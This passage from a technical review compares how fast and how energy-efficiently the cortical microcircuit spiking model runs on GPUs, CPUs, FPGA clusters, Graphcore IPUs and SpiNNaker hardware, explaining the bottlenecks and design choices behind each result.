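Senk and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the progress came from software and how much from newer chips, because most studies changed both. For the GPU programs, though, the two can be roughly separated, because Golosio and colleagues also ran the new software on old cards in their 2023 tests. GeNN improved from 1.84 to 0.65 on the same card, the V100, a gain of 2.8 times, and then to 0.27 on the RTX 4090, a further gain of 2.4 times. Part of the first gain comes from an easier test, because the 2018 program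 copied its spikes to the CPU after every step and the 2023 runs recorded none. NEST GPU improved from 1.64 to 0.88 on the V100 and then to 0.47 on the RTX 4090, so software and hardware contributed about equally there too.

The speedup of NEST on CPUs cannot be split this way, because the tenfold improvement that Kurth and colleagues report over the 2018 study came with both newer software and newer processors. Later versions of NEST are not necessarily faster. In 2023, Golosio and colleagues ran NEST 3.3 on a similar 128-core computer and measured 0.78 with DC input, slower than the 0.67 that Kurth and colleagues had obtained with version 2.14.1.

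A newer or more specialised GPU is not always faster either. With DC input, NEST GPU had a real-time factor of 0.73 on the A100, a data-centre card, but ran faster on the older V100 (0.64) and the RTX 2080 Ti (0.56). Golosio and colleagues could not explain why the A100 was slower than the V100. They attribute the RTX 4090's good results to its clock speed of 2.5 gigahertz, compared with 1.4 for the A100. GeNN, however, ran faster on the A100 than on the V100, so the ranking of cards also depends on the program.

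How much faster a GPU is than a CPU depends on the CPU. In the 2021 tests by Golosio and colleagues, NeuronGPU on an RTX 2080 Ti took 1.06 seconds to simulate one second of model time. NEST took almost 63 seconds, 59 times as long, on the same desktop computer's eight-core CPU. The 128-core computer in the 2023 tests took only 1.27 seconds with the same kind of input.

### The time it takes to launch a kernel

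The CPU has to launch every kernel, and a launch takes a few microseconds no matter how little the kernel does. The synapse kernel can't start until the neuron kernel has found all the spikes, and the usual way to make thousands of threads wait for one another is to end one kernel and launch the next. Senk and colleagues cite a measured minimum of 2.5 microseconds per launch on an NVIDIA DGX-1 computer. GeNN launches four kernels per step of the microcircuit model. With steps of 0.1 ms, or 100 microseconds, this limits the real-time factor to

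q ≥ (4 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.1.

Each step simulates 100 microseconds of activity and needs four kernel launches, which would take 10 microseconds in total at 2.5 microseconds each. GeNN could therefore run at most ten times faster than real time, even on a GPU with infinitely fast arithmetic and memory. At its best real-time factor of 0.27, a step takes 27 microseconds, and the launches would account for more than a third of that. A run at 100 times real time would have one microsecond per step, less than a single launch takes.

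Processing several steps at once reduces the number of kernel launches, but synaptic delays limit how many steps can be grouped. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) groups steps to reduce transfers between GPUs. Each GPU runs as many steps as the synaptic delay allows before it exchanges spikes with the others. Grouping doesn't help in the microcircuit model, whose shortest delay is a single step. A programmer can also keep one kernel running for the whole simulation and synchronise its threads inside the GPU. This avoids repeated launches, but the threads still have to wait for one another in every step. GeNN, as Senk and colleagues describe it, doesn't keep one kernel running in this way.

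In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues still listed GeNN's run on the RTX 4090 as the best GPU result. Senk and colleagues had named NVIDIA's GH200, which the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich uses in groups of four, as an obvious next target. Anyone who compares a new neuromorphic machine with the best listed GPU result is therefore comparing new hardware with a card that researchers tested in 2023. With four launches per step, though, a faster GPU could improve on 0.27 by a factor of 2.7 at most, unless the launches also became faster.

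### Procedural connectivity

The microcircuit model takes up 3.1 gigabytes in GeNN, which fits in the memory of even a cheap GPU. Larger models soon exceed a GPU's memory. Knight and Nowotny (2020) point out in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* that even small mammals have trillions of synapses. At four bytes each, a trillion synapses take up four terabytes.

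Their solution is procedural connectivity, which stores no synapses. Each sending neuron has a fixed seed for a random-number generator. Whenever the neuron fires, the GPU restarts the generator from that seed and gets the same targets, weights and delays. The program needs memory for the neurons, the ring buffers and the connection rule, but the synapses exist only while a spike is being delivered. The method suits GPUs because they have spare computing capacity but limited memory. According to Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021), Eugene Izhikevich used it in 2005, when computers were too slow for it to catch on.

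Suppose a neuron connects to each neuron in another population with probability p = 0.1. To avoid testing every possible target, the program draws the number of neurons to skip before the next one. This number is ln(U)/ln(1 − p), rounded down, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first U is 0.5, the program skips 6 neurons and connects to neuron 7. If the second is 0.3, it skips 11 more and connects to neuron 19. The same seed always produces the same values of U, and therefore the same targets. Knight and Nowotny had already used this formula in 2018 to build networks on the GPU.

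In 2021 they applied procedural connectivity to a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The weights alone would take up 97 gigabytes at four bytes each, but the simulation ran on one Titan RTX GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA reports that the simulation took 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. A University of Sussex news release, *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021), says the method allows brain models of "almost unlimited size" on a desktop PC. This is true of the memory for synapses, but simulation time still grows with the number of synaptic events. Senk and colleagues describe the macaque model as far from real time on every simulator that has run it.

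Procedural connectivity works only if a short rule can generate the synapses. It can't provide the wiring for a brain emulation, which has to use a measured wiring diagram, a list of particular connections that no seed will reproduce. The program also has to store learned weights, because the generator would return the original ones. It could still regenerate the targets and delays, but the macaque model's weights alone would again take 97 gigabytes if every synapse could learn.

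### Signs of a poor match

Running out of memory is the easiest problem to recognise, because the network fails to build. Golosio and colleagues ran out in 2023 with a million neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron on an A100 with 40 gigabytes, which left four bytes per synapse, only enough for a weight. In GeNN, connections that learn take twice as much memory, because the software has to find a neuron's incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones. Fixed connections that all have the same weight can take up much less. Knight and Nowotny stored such connections between 90,000 excitatory and 22,500 inhibitory neurons using one bit for each possible pair of neurons, which needed 241 mebibytes instead of 867.

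Idle cores are harder to notice, since the program runs normally. One sign is low power draw. The V100 can draw 250 watts, but in the 2018 test it never drew more than 88. Another is that a smaller network runs hardly any faster. When Knight and Nowotny reduced the microcircuit model to a quarter of its size, launching kernels and copying spikes took 65 to 90% of the time on their three desktop GPUs. At that size, a 15-watt Jetson module, whose CPU and GPU share one memory, ran the model faster than a desktop gaming card. In *Spark* (2026), a paper on a simulator of that name, the GPU version of the Brian simulator was slower than every CPU program in the test. *Spark* suggests that populations of about 10,000 neurons may have been too small for Brian's GPU version, and that the large number of spikes also slowed it down.

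Adding computers can make a simulation slower. In the 2018 study by van Albada and colleagues, NEST ran fastest on 12 of the 32 available computers. With more computers, the added time spent exchanging spikes exceeded the time saved on everything else. Building the neural network, which needs little communication, kept getting faster up to 32. Faster connections between computers help only to a limited extent. Senk and colleagues put the delay of a single message at 5 microseconds on an older InfiniBand network and 0.5 on a modern one, but a simulation running at 100 times real time has to complete each step within one microsecond.

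GPU clusters have the same weakness. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran the macaque model on 32 V100 cards, one for each area, about 15 times slower than real time. A single V100 runs the microcircuit model slightly faster than real time. Each card in the macaque run had on average about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit model, which explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from higher activity in some areas, exchanging spikes between cards and waiting for the slowest card. Before paying for a larger cluster, a buyer can run the intended network on one, two and four machines to see whether the time per step still falls.

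## Running spiking networks on FPGA clusters and on-chip-memory AI accelerators

GPUs spend much of each time step launching kernels and waiting for memory. FPGAs can instead carry spikes between neurons through circuits that the user configures for that purpose. AI accelerators with large on-chip memories still run programs, but they can store every synapse beside the core that uses it. Machines of both kinds have run the microcircuit model more than 20 times faster than real time. That is five to six times faster than the best listed GPU result, although the GPU run used the more demanding Poisson drive.

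### How an FPGA carries a spike

An FPGA is a grid of small blocks whose functions and connections the user can set. The simplest block is a lookup table. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) describes one with two inputs. It stores four bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit that matches the current inputs. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1 makes the table an AND gate, and storing 0, 1, 1, 1 makes it an OR gate. A large FPGA has hundreds of thousands of these tables, along with arithmetic units and small pieces of on-chip memory. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware language or a form of C or C++, and a program called a synthesiser converts the description into a file that configures the chip.

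CPUs and GPUs must fetch and decode instructions before executing them. An FPGA has no instructions to fetch, because the data flow directly through its circuit. This makes up for the FPGA's slow clock, which ran at about 600 megahertz in the tests by Lindqvist and Podobas, compared with over 3 gigahertz in a desktop CPU. In the neuroAIx cluster, described below, the circuit that updates neurons has 30 stages and starts on a new neuron every 5.3 nanoseconds, so it finishes 255 neurons in about 1.5 microseconds.

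When a neuron crosses its threshold, this circuit sends the neuron's number to a router on the same chip. The router sends it over a cable to another FPGA, where other circuits look up the neuron's synapses and add their weights to the ring buffers. No processor handles the spike along the way. A message between two neuroAIx boards takes about 0.8 microseconds, a third of the time it takes to launch a GPU kernel.

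### The INC-3000 and its master node

IBM built the INC-3000 for research on general AI. It has 432 FPGAs in a 12 × 12 × 3 mesh, each connected mainly to its neighbours. Heittmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit model on 305 of them, with up to 256 neurons on each, and reached 4.06 times real-time speed with a Poisson drive.

Each FPGA had to handle almost a million synapses. Storing them would have taken 43 megabits, and the chip has only 19.2 megabits of on-chip memory. External memory was available but slower, so Heittmann and colleagues used procedural connectivity, in which a dedicated circuit on each FPGA regenerates the synapses from stored seeds. This reduced the network description from more than 2.5 gigabytes to 348 megabytes. Preparing and loading it still took about three and a half minutes, almost as long as the machine needed to simulate 15 minutes of model time.

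Synchronizing the FPGAs limited the machine's speed. After finishing a time step, every FPGA sends a message to a master node at the centre of the mesh. When all the messages have arrived, the master broadcasts a signal to start the next step. Spikes take the same route, first to the master and then to all the other FPGAs, so they arrive before the start signal. Each hop takes about 1 microsecond, and the full exchange takes 18. Each step simulates 100 microseconds, so the machine could never run more than 100/18, or 5.6, times faster than real time. In practice, a step took 24.6 microseconds on average.

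Because of this bottleneck, more complicated neurons take little extra time to simulate. Heittmann and colleagues designed circuits for several nonlinear neuron models and estimated that speed would vary by only about 7%.

### How neuroAIx reached 20 times real time

Tobias Gemmeke's group at RWTH Aachen University built neuroAIx from 35 off-the-shelf FPGA boards. According to *Building on models*, an article on computational neuroscience, the project grew out of a discussion with neuroscientists who wanted simulations faster than real time so that they could study slow learning and try many parameter values. *neuroAIx-Framework* reports that the machine ran the microcircuit model 20.36 times faster than real time, in a run of 15 minutes of model time with a DC drive. This was five times faster than the INC-3000, and a newer manufacturing process doesn't explain the difference, because both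 machines use FPGAs of the same 28 nm generation.

Most of the gain came from the connections between boards. The boards form a grid with seven rows of five, and cables link each board directly to the ten others in its row and column. A spike first goes to those ten boards. The six in the sender's column then forward it along their own rows to the remaining 24, so every spike arrives within two hops.

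The cluster also has no master. After each update, a board sends a short message down each of its cables, behind the last spike for that cable. Once a board has received these messages from all its neighbours, it has all their spikes too. Some spikes need a second hop, so the boards repeat the exchange before they start the next step. In a test on 25 boards with no spikes, the two exchanges added 2.1 microseconds to each step, compared with 18 on the INC-3000. This saving accounts for about 16 microseconds of the 20-microsecond difference between the two machines' step times.

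Even so, coordination takes up most of the time. A step of the full model took 4.9 microseconds on the 35 boards, and a step still took 3.0 microseconds when the Aachen group cut the model to 77 neurons. A single board, which has no others to wait for, ran the 77 neurons 124 times faster than real time.

neuroAIx keeps its synapses in external memory, at 7 bytes each. Each board pads its lists of synapses to the same length, so it can calculate where a list starts instead of looking it up. This wastes memory but saves one slow memory access per spike. Because neuroAIx stores every synapse, it can load a measured wiring diagram, and it could in principle change the weights during a simulation. The published run used fixed weights, and Senk and colleagues list plasticity among the planned additions.

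With 1,929 neurons on each board, the simulation ran at close to 20 times real time as the cluster grew from 8 boards to 30, slowing only slightly. This speed can't hold indefinitely, because every spike goes to every board, so the traffic each board receives grows with the whole network even if its own share of neurons stays the same. For much larger systems, *neuroAIx-Framework* recommends sending spikes only where they are needed, over extra cables between distant boards.

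### What it costs to change the model

Researchers can change the wiring, weights and delays on neuroAIx by loading new data, as long as the network stays within the limits of the circuits. These allow 89,600 neurons in total and delays of up to 64 steps for excitatory synapses and 32 for inhibitory ones. To add a new neuron model, researchers have to rewrite the C++ description of the neuron circuit and synthesise the complete design again. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that this takes substantially longer than compiling software. FPGAs can reload one part of a circuit while the rest keeps its state, but this shortens only the loading, because the new circuit must still be synthesised.

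A group has to reconfigure the FPGAs for each neuron model it uses, so comparing many models takes more work than running one model for months. Reconfiguring is still far cheaper than manufacturing a new chip, which is the only way to change the fixed circuits of other neuromorphic hardware.

### Single FPGAs and DeepSouth

Lindqvist and Podobas avoided communication between boards by fitting the microcircuit model onto one high-end FPGA. Their best version ran 25% faster than real time with a Poisson drive, a speed limited by the FPGA's on-chip memory. It used less than 21 nanojoules per synaptic event, less than half as much as neuroAIx. The argument for using a single FPGA is its low energy use, because GeNN on an RTX 4090 had already run the model almost three times faster in 2023. Lindqvist and Podobas still describe their speed as competitive with the best GPU simulators.

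Western Sydney University's DeepSouth project aims for size instead. Intel's 2021 brief *Neuromorphic Computing at Human Scale on Reconfigurable Hardware* describes the university's plan for a machine with 168 FPGAs in three racks, drawing up to 38.8 kilowatts. Its theoretical peak would be 86 trillion synaptic operations per second, which Intel compares with estimates of 20 to 118 trillion for the human cortex. The stated purpose was to let neuroscientists and AI researchers test different network designs at that scale without making new chips.

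The peak figure works out at 512 billion operations per second for each FPGA, whose high-bandwidth memory delivers 512 billion bytes per second, or one byte per operation. By comparison, neuroAIx reads seven bytes for each synapse. The planned machine needs fewer because its neurons share connection patterns. It groups 100 neurons into a minicolumn and up to 128 minicolumns into a hypercolumn, and it stores the connection patterns in 2.1 million tables. The memory of all 168 boards adds up to 2.7 terabytes, enough for about 380 billion synapses at 7 bytes each, while Intel's lower estimate for the human cortex is 60 trillion. The machine could therefore run a very large network with repeated wiring, but not one of the same size with a separate weight for every synapse.

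The comparisons of microcircuit runs by Senk and colleagues (2025) and Schöfmann and colleagues (October 2026) include no result for DeepSouth, so its speed and accuracy can't yet be compared with those of the other FPGA systems.

### Four IPUs with every synapse on chip

Schöfmann and colleagues aimed to match neuroAIx on a commercial chip that researchers can program in C++. They used four of Graphcore's Bow IPUs, which together have 5,888 cores with 624 kibibytes of memory each. Scattered accesses within a core's own memory take no extra time, so the difficulty is getting each spike to the right cores.

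A simple scheme would give each core 13 neurons and all the synapses that lead to them. About 25 neurons fire in each time step, and every core would have to check all 25 spikes. A neuron has 3,880 synapses, fewer than there are cores, so a core would find less than one synapse per spike on average, and most of the checking would be wasted.

The IPU program instead assigns each core to one of 16 source groups and one of 368 target groups, with one core for each of the 5,888 pairs (16 × 368). A source group contains about 4,800 neurons and a target group about 210. Each core stores only the synapses from neurons in its source group to neurons in its target group.

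Suppose a neuron in source group 3 fires. The cores of that group pack all their spikes from the current step into one list, which contains 1.5 spikes on average. They send the list to the matching core in each of the 368 target groups. Each of these cores has fewer spikes to check but more synapses to process for each spike, about ten.

The 16 cores of a target group all deliver spikes to the same 210 neurons. Each core has its own copy of these neurons' ring buffers, so the cores can work at the same time. At every step, the group adds up the 16 copies of the current slot, and the sums become the neurons' input.

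Using more source groups shortens the lists to check but makes the target groups larger, with more copies to store and add up. On four IPUs, the program ran out of memory with either 4 or 64 source groups and was fastest with 16.

With this arrangement, the microcircuit model ran 22.7 times faster than real time. This was 11% faster than on neuroAIx with the same DC drive. Its firing statistics over 15 minutes of model time closely matched those from NEST.

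| System | Chips | Background input | Time per 0.1 ms step (µs) | Real-time factor | New neuron model requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INC-3000 | 305 FPGAs | Poisson | 24.6 | 0.25 | synthesis |
| neuroAIx | 35 FPGAs | DC | 4.9 | 0.05 | synthesis |
| Lindqvist and Podobas | 1 FPGA | Poisson | 79 | 0.79 | synthesis |
| Schöfmann and colleagues | 4 IPUs | DC | 4.4 | 0.044 | compiling, in seconds |

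The four IPUs drew about 290 watts in total, or 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. The figure for neuroAIx is 48 nanojoules, 3.6 times as much, but it covers whole boards, while the IPU figure covers only the chips. The FPGAs used less than half of the neuroAIx boards' power, so the ratio for chips alone is below 1.8. That comparison unfairly favors neuroAIx because it leaves out the external memory neuroAIx needs to run, so the fair ratio is probably between the two. Lindqvist and Podobas estimated 9 nanojoules for their FPGA chip alone, which is less than the IPU figure, but their chip ran at about one eighteenth of the speed.

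### Why delivery handles one synapse at a time

Vector instructions save time by applying one operation to several neighbouring values at once. The IPU program updates neurons in pairs this way, and it reads four values at a time when it adds up the ring buffers. Spike delivery can't use this method because the address for each weight depends on the synapse's target and delay. One weight may belong in slot 8 of neuron 12 and the next in slot 21 of neuron 157, so the core has to add the weights one by one. Weights of 16 bits passed the accuracy checks, but the IPU writes at least 32 bits at a time, and realigning the data cancelled the gain from using smaller numbers.

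Delivery is therefore the slowest phase. Each core divides its target neurons among six threads, so two threads never write to the same slot and the program doesn't need the atomic additions that GeNN uses. But all the cores must wait for the busiest thread. A thread delivers 2.7 synaptic events per step on average, but Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest of the 35,328 threads delivers about 18.

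### Why eight IPUs were slower than four

When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the model over eight IPUs instead of four, the top speed fell to 15.6 times real time, because each step took 6.4 microseconds instead of 4.4. Each core had half as many neurons to update, but this saved little time because updating was already the quickest phase. Exchanging spikes and synchronising across the additional chips added more time than that.

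The record therefore comes from a model that only just fits on the smallest possible number of chips. The next larger benchmark models have at least ten times as many neurons and would need many more IPUs. Schöfmann and colleagues expect the extra communication to matter less for networks whose neuron equations take more computation or whose activity is mostly local, but they have not tested this.

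They also see the IPU as a good candidate for studying learning, since it would simulate a day of model time in about an hour. That estimate comes from a run with fixed weights, and plasticity would slow the simulation down. Growing new synapses would also require reserving spare memory in advance, because the compiler fixes the size of all data in an IPU program.

### Other accelerators and continued support

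The grouping method doesn't depend on the IPU. Schöfmann and colleagues mention Cerebras's chips and IBM's NorthPole as other machine-learning hardware that puts memory next to the processing, but their comparison includes no microcircuit run on either. Spiking networks had run on IPUs before, but for deep learning rather than as models of brain tissue. So the only direct evidence so far that this approach works for biological networks comes from one type of accelerator.

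The IPU program relies on Poplar, Graphcore's software kit, and on code hand-tuned for the chip. Moving the program to another accelerator would mean rewriting that code, so a laboratory that wants to use it should first confirm that Graphcore still sells the Bow IPU and maintains Poplar.

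## Running networks in real time on SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2

The FPGA clusters and the IPUs run the microcircuit model much faster than real time, but their processors have to wait for one another after every time step. Each SpiNNaker core starts its next step when its own timer goes off, whether or not the others have finished, because Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester designed the machine to run at the speed of the brain. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), a paper on the plans for the second generation, describes the principle as "time models itself". The cores typically exchange spikes every millisecond, and each millisecond represents one millisecond in the brain.

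### Small cores without a common clock

A SpiNNaker chip has 18 ARM968 cores, which are small, low-power processors running at 200 megahertz. Each core has 64 kilobytes of on-chip memory for data and 32 for its program. The cores on a chip share 128 megabytes of external memory, which holds the synapses. Six links connect each chip to its neighbours, and a board carries 48 chips.

The neurons exist only in software, so researchers can change the neuron model by compiling a new C program. An idle core sleeps until its timer or an incoming spike wakes it. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester compares this to a real neuron, which has nothing to respond to until a spike arrives. He adds that keeping memory close to the cores restricts the algorithms such machines can run.

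All the chips on a board take their timing from one crystal, but each board has its own, and crystals differ slightly in speed. Without correction, the boards' timers would drift apart over a long run until spikes landed in the wrong time step. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy in which one core sends out a time signal every two seconds and the other chips use it to correct their timers. This kept the timers on 12 boards within 5 microseconds of each other, a twentieth of a 0.1 ms step.

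### The path of one spike

SpiNNaker uses multicast routing to deliver spikes. When a neuron spikes, its core sends a single small packet, and the routers copy it wherever the paths to its destinations split. On a computer that can send a message to only one destination at a time, a neuron with targets on 100 chips would need 100 messages per spike.

The packet carries a 32-bit key that identifies the neuron that fired, rather than a list of destinations. In the version by Rhodes and colleagues, 6 bits of the key give the neuron's number within its group of 64, 9 bits give the group's number within its population, and the other 17 help with routing. Each chip's router looks up the key in a table, where the matching entry lists the links and local cores that should get a copy. If a spike has targets on three chips in a row, for example, the sender emits one packet, and each router along the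 row copies it to its own cores and forwards it to the next chip. A router takes about 0.5 microseconds to process a packet, and a link between boards adds 0.9.

The receiving core puts the key in a queue and searches a second table to find where the synapses from that population begin in the chip's external memory. It then works out which row belongs to the neuron that fired. If the key stands for neuron 5 of group 10, the row is 10 × 64 + 5 = 645. The core copies this row into its own memory, goes through the synapses one by one and adds each weight to the target neuron's ring buffer. A synapse takes only 4 bytes, because the router has already delivered the spike to the right core and the synapse only has to identify a neuron on that core. A spike with a single target on the core takes 3.55 microseconds to process.

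### Why the microcircuit model first ran 20 times slower than real time

The microcircuit model needs about 1.2 gigabytes at 4 bytes per synapse, which would fit in the external memory of ten chips. But when van Albada and colleagues ran the model in 2018, they needed 217 chips and still had to slow the simulation down by a factor of 20, because the limit was the cores' processing time rather than memory.

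SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of 1 ms and 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron. Van Albada and colleagues reported that the microcircuit model uses steps of 0.1 ms and has about 10,000 incoming synapses per neuron, and they estimated the work for one core as follows.

| Clock cycles per ms of model time | Original design | Microcircuit model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron updates | 20,000 | 200,000 |
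| Synapse processing | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

A core running at 200 megahertz has 200,000 cycles per millisecond, so the model should have run ten times slower than real time. Overheads doubled the slowdown to twenty times. The round figure of 10,000 synapses is too high for this model, so the overheads were probably even larger.

Some of the extra load came from the software. The ring buffers had only 16 slots, enough for delays of up to 1.6 ms, and the average excitatory delay is 1.5 ms. Many spikes therefore went through additional cores, which held them and sent them on later as new packets. With a Poisson drive, other cores generated the background input and sent that as packets too. Some cores received more than 300 packets per step, while the whole network produced only about 25 spikes per step.

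Van Albada and colleagues expected the simulation to run faster with fewer neurons on each core. They couldn't go below 80 per core, because dividing the network more finely would have overfilled the routing tables. Rhodes and colleagues doubted that using fewer neurons per core would have helped much. A core with fewer neurons still receives nearly as many spikes, and it has to look up each one regardless of how many targets it finds.

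### How the same chips reached real time

Rhodes and colleagues instead divided the work for each group of neurons among five cores on the same chip:

- One core updates 64 neurons.
- Two cores process excitatory spikes, each from half of the sending neurons.
- One core processes inhibitory spikes.
- One core generates the Poisson background input. With a DC drive, the group does without it.

The five cores pass their results to one another through the chip's external memory, so the background input no longer travels as packets. Moving the neurons off the synapse cores also freed enough memory for ring buffers of 255 slots, or 25.5 ms, so long delays no longer needed the detour. A new layout of the key cut the table that each synapse core searches from more than 1,000 entries to four.

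The division matters most when many neurons fire at once. In the period that Rhodes and colleagues analysed, the network produced an average of 17 excitatory and 8 inhibitory spikes per 0.1 ms step, with peaks of 55 and 38. A synapse core can process about 26 spikes per step, so one core handling everything would often have fallen behind. Three cores can cope with all but the highest peaks.

Each step follows a fixed timetable. Updating 64 neurons takes 67 microseconds, which leaves about 30 for the last spikes to arrive. Ten microseconds before the end of the step, the synapse cores stop and write their totals to the shared memory for the next update. They discard any spikes still in the queue, so the simulation never runs late but loses that input.

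The run with a Poisson drive had 0.76% fewer synaptic events than a NEST simulation with the same kind of drive. The DC run had 2.98% fewer, but Rhodes and colleagues compared it with the same Poisson-driven NEST simulation, so some of the difference may come from the input. Firing rates, irregularity and correlations agreed well with NEST, but the comparison covered only nine seconds of activity, too short to rule out a small error in the correlations. Such an error is plausible because the cores discard spikes mainly when many neurons fire together.

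This was the first real-time simulation of the microcircuit model on any machine, and several runs lasted 12 hours without a failure. The Poisson version occupied 6,050 cores on 404 chips, three times as many cores as in 2018, with only 192 neurons on each chip. *Building on models* concludes from the SpiNNaker work that performance on custom hardware is hard to judge because it depends on how developers map the problem to the machine. In this case, new software made the same chips 20 times faster, but GPUs overtook them in 2021.

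Rhodes and colleagues expect larger networks to run in real time too if the machine grows with them, but they note a possible obstacle in spikes sent to cores where they have no target. For some populations, these made up about half of the spikes that reached a synapse core, and the core still had to look each one up. Larger models have sparser connections, so this share could rise unless the routers filter out such spikes.

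### The drop in energy per synaptic event

The new software also reduced the energy per synaptic event from 5.9 microjoules in the 2018 run to 0.60 with a DC drive and 0.63 with a Poisson drive. Senk and colleagues give 4.4 microjoules for the 2018 run, without explaining the difference. Van Albada and colleagues report 4.4 for NEST without the network switch, so the two figures may have been confused. The power reading supports 5.9. SpiNNaker drew 277 watts and took 20 seconds to simulate one second, using 5,540 joules for 0.96 billion events, or about 5.8 microjoules each.

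The energy saving came entirely from speed. In the 2019 DC run, the machine drew about 550 watts, twice as much as before, but finished 20 times faster. Its 12 boards drew about 410 watts when idle, so about three quarters of the energy went to keeping the boards switched on. Nearly half of them held no neurons, because the software reserves boards in fixed arrangements.

Van Albada and colleagues expected better software to fit the model on about 320 cores and run it in real time at 0.03 microjoules per event. But the DC version needed 15 times as many cores and 20 times as much energy.

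### The SpiNNaker2 chip

TU Dresden and the University of Manchester have been developing SpiNNaker2 since 2013. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished design, which keeps SpiNNaker's small programmable cores and multicast routing. Each chip has 152 cores for running networks and one for management, so some descriptions count 152 cores and others 153.

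| | SpiNNaker | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 130 nm | 22 nm |
| Chip area | 102 mm² | 102 mm² |
| Cores for general use | 18 | 152 |
| On-chip memory | 1.8 megabytes | 19.8 megabytes |
| External memory per chip | 128 megabytes | up to 8 gigabytes |
| Power per chip | 0.36 to 1 watt | 0.24 to 2.2 watts |
| Stated capacity | 16,000 neurons | 150,000 neurons |

SpiNNaker2's cores handle floating-point numbers, and each has circuits for operations that the first generation did in software. One circuit calculates exponentials about five times faster than the core can alone, which helps with learning rules that depend on spike timing. Another generates random numbers, and a third multiplies matrices for conventional AI models. Incoming spikes now go straight into memory without interrupting the core.

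A core can also change its speed from one step to the next. It runs at 150 megahertz and a low voltage when few spikes have arrived, and at 300 megahertz and a higher voltage when many have. On a network that recognises hand gestures, this used 28% less energy than running at full speed throughout, and every step still finished within 1 ms.

The stated capacity of 150,000 neurons assumes time steps of 1 ms and about 1,000 neurons per core. At that density, Scholze and colleagues measured up to 12 million synaptic events per second on each core, or 1.8 billion per chip. This is about as many events per neuron as in the microcircuit model, but the time steps were ten times as long and the neuron model was simpler, leaving out the gradual decay of synaptic currents.

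A SpiNNaker2 core simulating 256 neurons handled 15.1 million events per second, compared with 6.1 million in an earlier test of the first generation. Scholze and colleagues say the results cannot yet be compared fairly because the older test used a more complex neuron model and kept its synapses in external memory. Senk and colleagues mention an expected tenfold improvement in density and energy efficiency.

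### Stated capacity and networks actually run

The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and more than five million cores, half the number planned in *SpiNNaker 2*, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Vogginger (2025), in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, says the machine will be able to simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. That is roughly 150,000 neurons for each chip, so it is the number the machine could hold under the conditions above. In July 2026, the software for running large networks on it was still in development.

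Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has a smaller system, which Sandia Lab News' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* credits with 175 million neurons. This matches 24 boards of 48 chips with 1,000 neurons on every core. Its first jobs were physics simulations, including random walks that calculate how heat flows through an object. The article also calls the chips 18 times more efficient than GPUs. The figure probably comes from a small language model, which used 18 times less energy per run on SpiNNaker2 than on an A100 GPU but took eight times as long. (Sandia also has Intel's Hala Point, a different neuromorphic machine that Sandia News lists at 1.15 billion neurons.)

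First-generation SpiNNaker chips had a stated capacity of 16,000 neurons each, but held at most 256 when running the microcircuit model, about 60 times fewer. If SpiNNaker2's capacity fell by the same factor on a similar model, the Dresden machine would hold around 80 million neurons instead of 5 billion. It may do better because its cores are faster and have more memory, but nobody has published a test.

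As of late 2026, there seem to be no measured results for the microcircuit model, or any other large model of brain tissue, on SpiNNaker2. The largest spiking network that Scholze and colleagues demonstrate is the gesture recogniser, which has 7,859 neurons and runs on part of one chip. The largest brain model with published results on either generation appears to be the microcircuit model, with 77,169 neurons.

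The current software for spiking networks keeps every synapse in on-chip memory, so the microcircuit model would need at least 30 chips even at 2 bytes per synapse. Support for external memory would remove this limit, but reading synapses from there takes longer, so the chips might not reach the measured event rates.

*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that a small network on a single SpiNNaker2 chip took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, 100 to 1,000 times less than on a consumer CPU or GPU. This implies that the GPU took at least 500 microseconds per step for a network of no more than 512 nodes. GeNN takes 27 microseconds per step for the whole microcircuit model on an RTX 4090, so the GPU program in this comparison was probably far from the fastest available.

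### What a fixed real-time speed offers and costs

A simulation that controls a robot must finish every step on time. Rhodes and colleagues call this true real time and distinguish it from mean real time, in which a computer simulates ten seconds in ten seconds overall but may fall behind during a burst of spikes and catch up afterwards. The delay does not matter to a researcher who analyses the results later, but a robot would receive its command late. The same problem arises in any closed loop, where the network's output changes its next input.

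Robots also suit the original SpiNNaker design because 1 ms time steps are usually short enough for them, according to van Albada and colleagues. Scholze and colleagues used one SpiNNaker2 chip to steer a four-wheeled rover by hand gestures, with three cores handling the sensor data and the driving commands. The gesture classifier was a conventional neural network, so the rover demonstrates the chip's connections to sensors and motors more than its ability to simulate a brain.

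Running at the speed of the brain is a disadvantage for research that doesn't involve a robot. Simulating 24 hours of learning takes 24 hours, while Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that four IPUs would take about one hour, not counting the extra computation for plasticity. Senk and colleagues consider faster simulation worth pursuing for everything except closed loops. SpiNNaker's timers are programmable, so a small network can use shorter intervals, as the sequence generator did. But the microcircuit model already used all the available time at 0.1 ms per step, and a faster run would have discarded more spikes.

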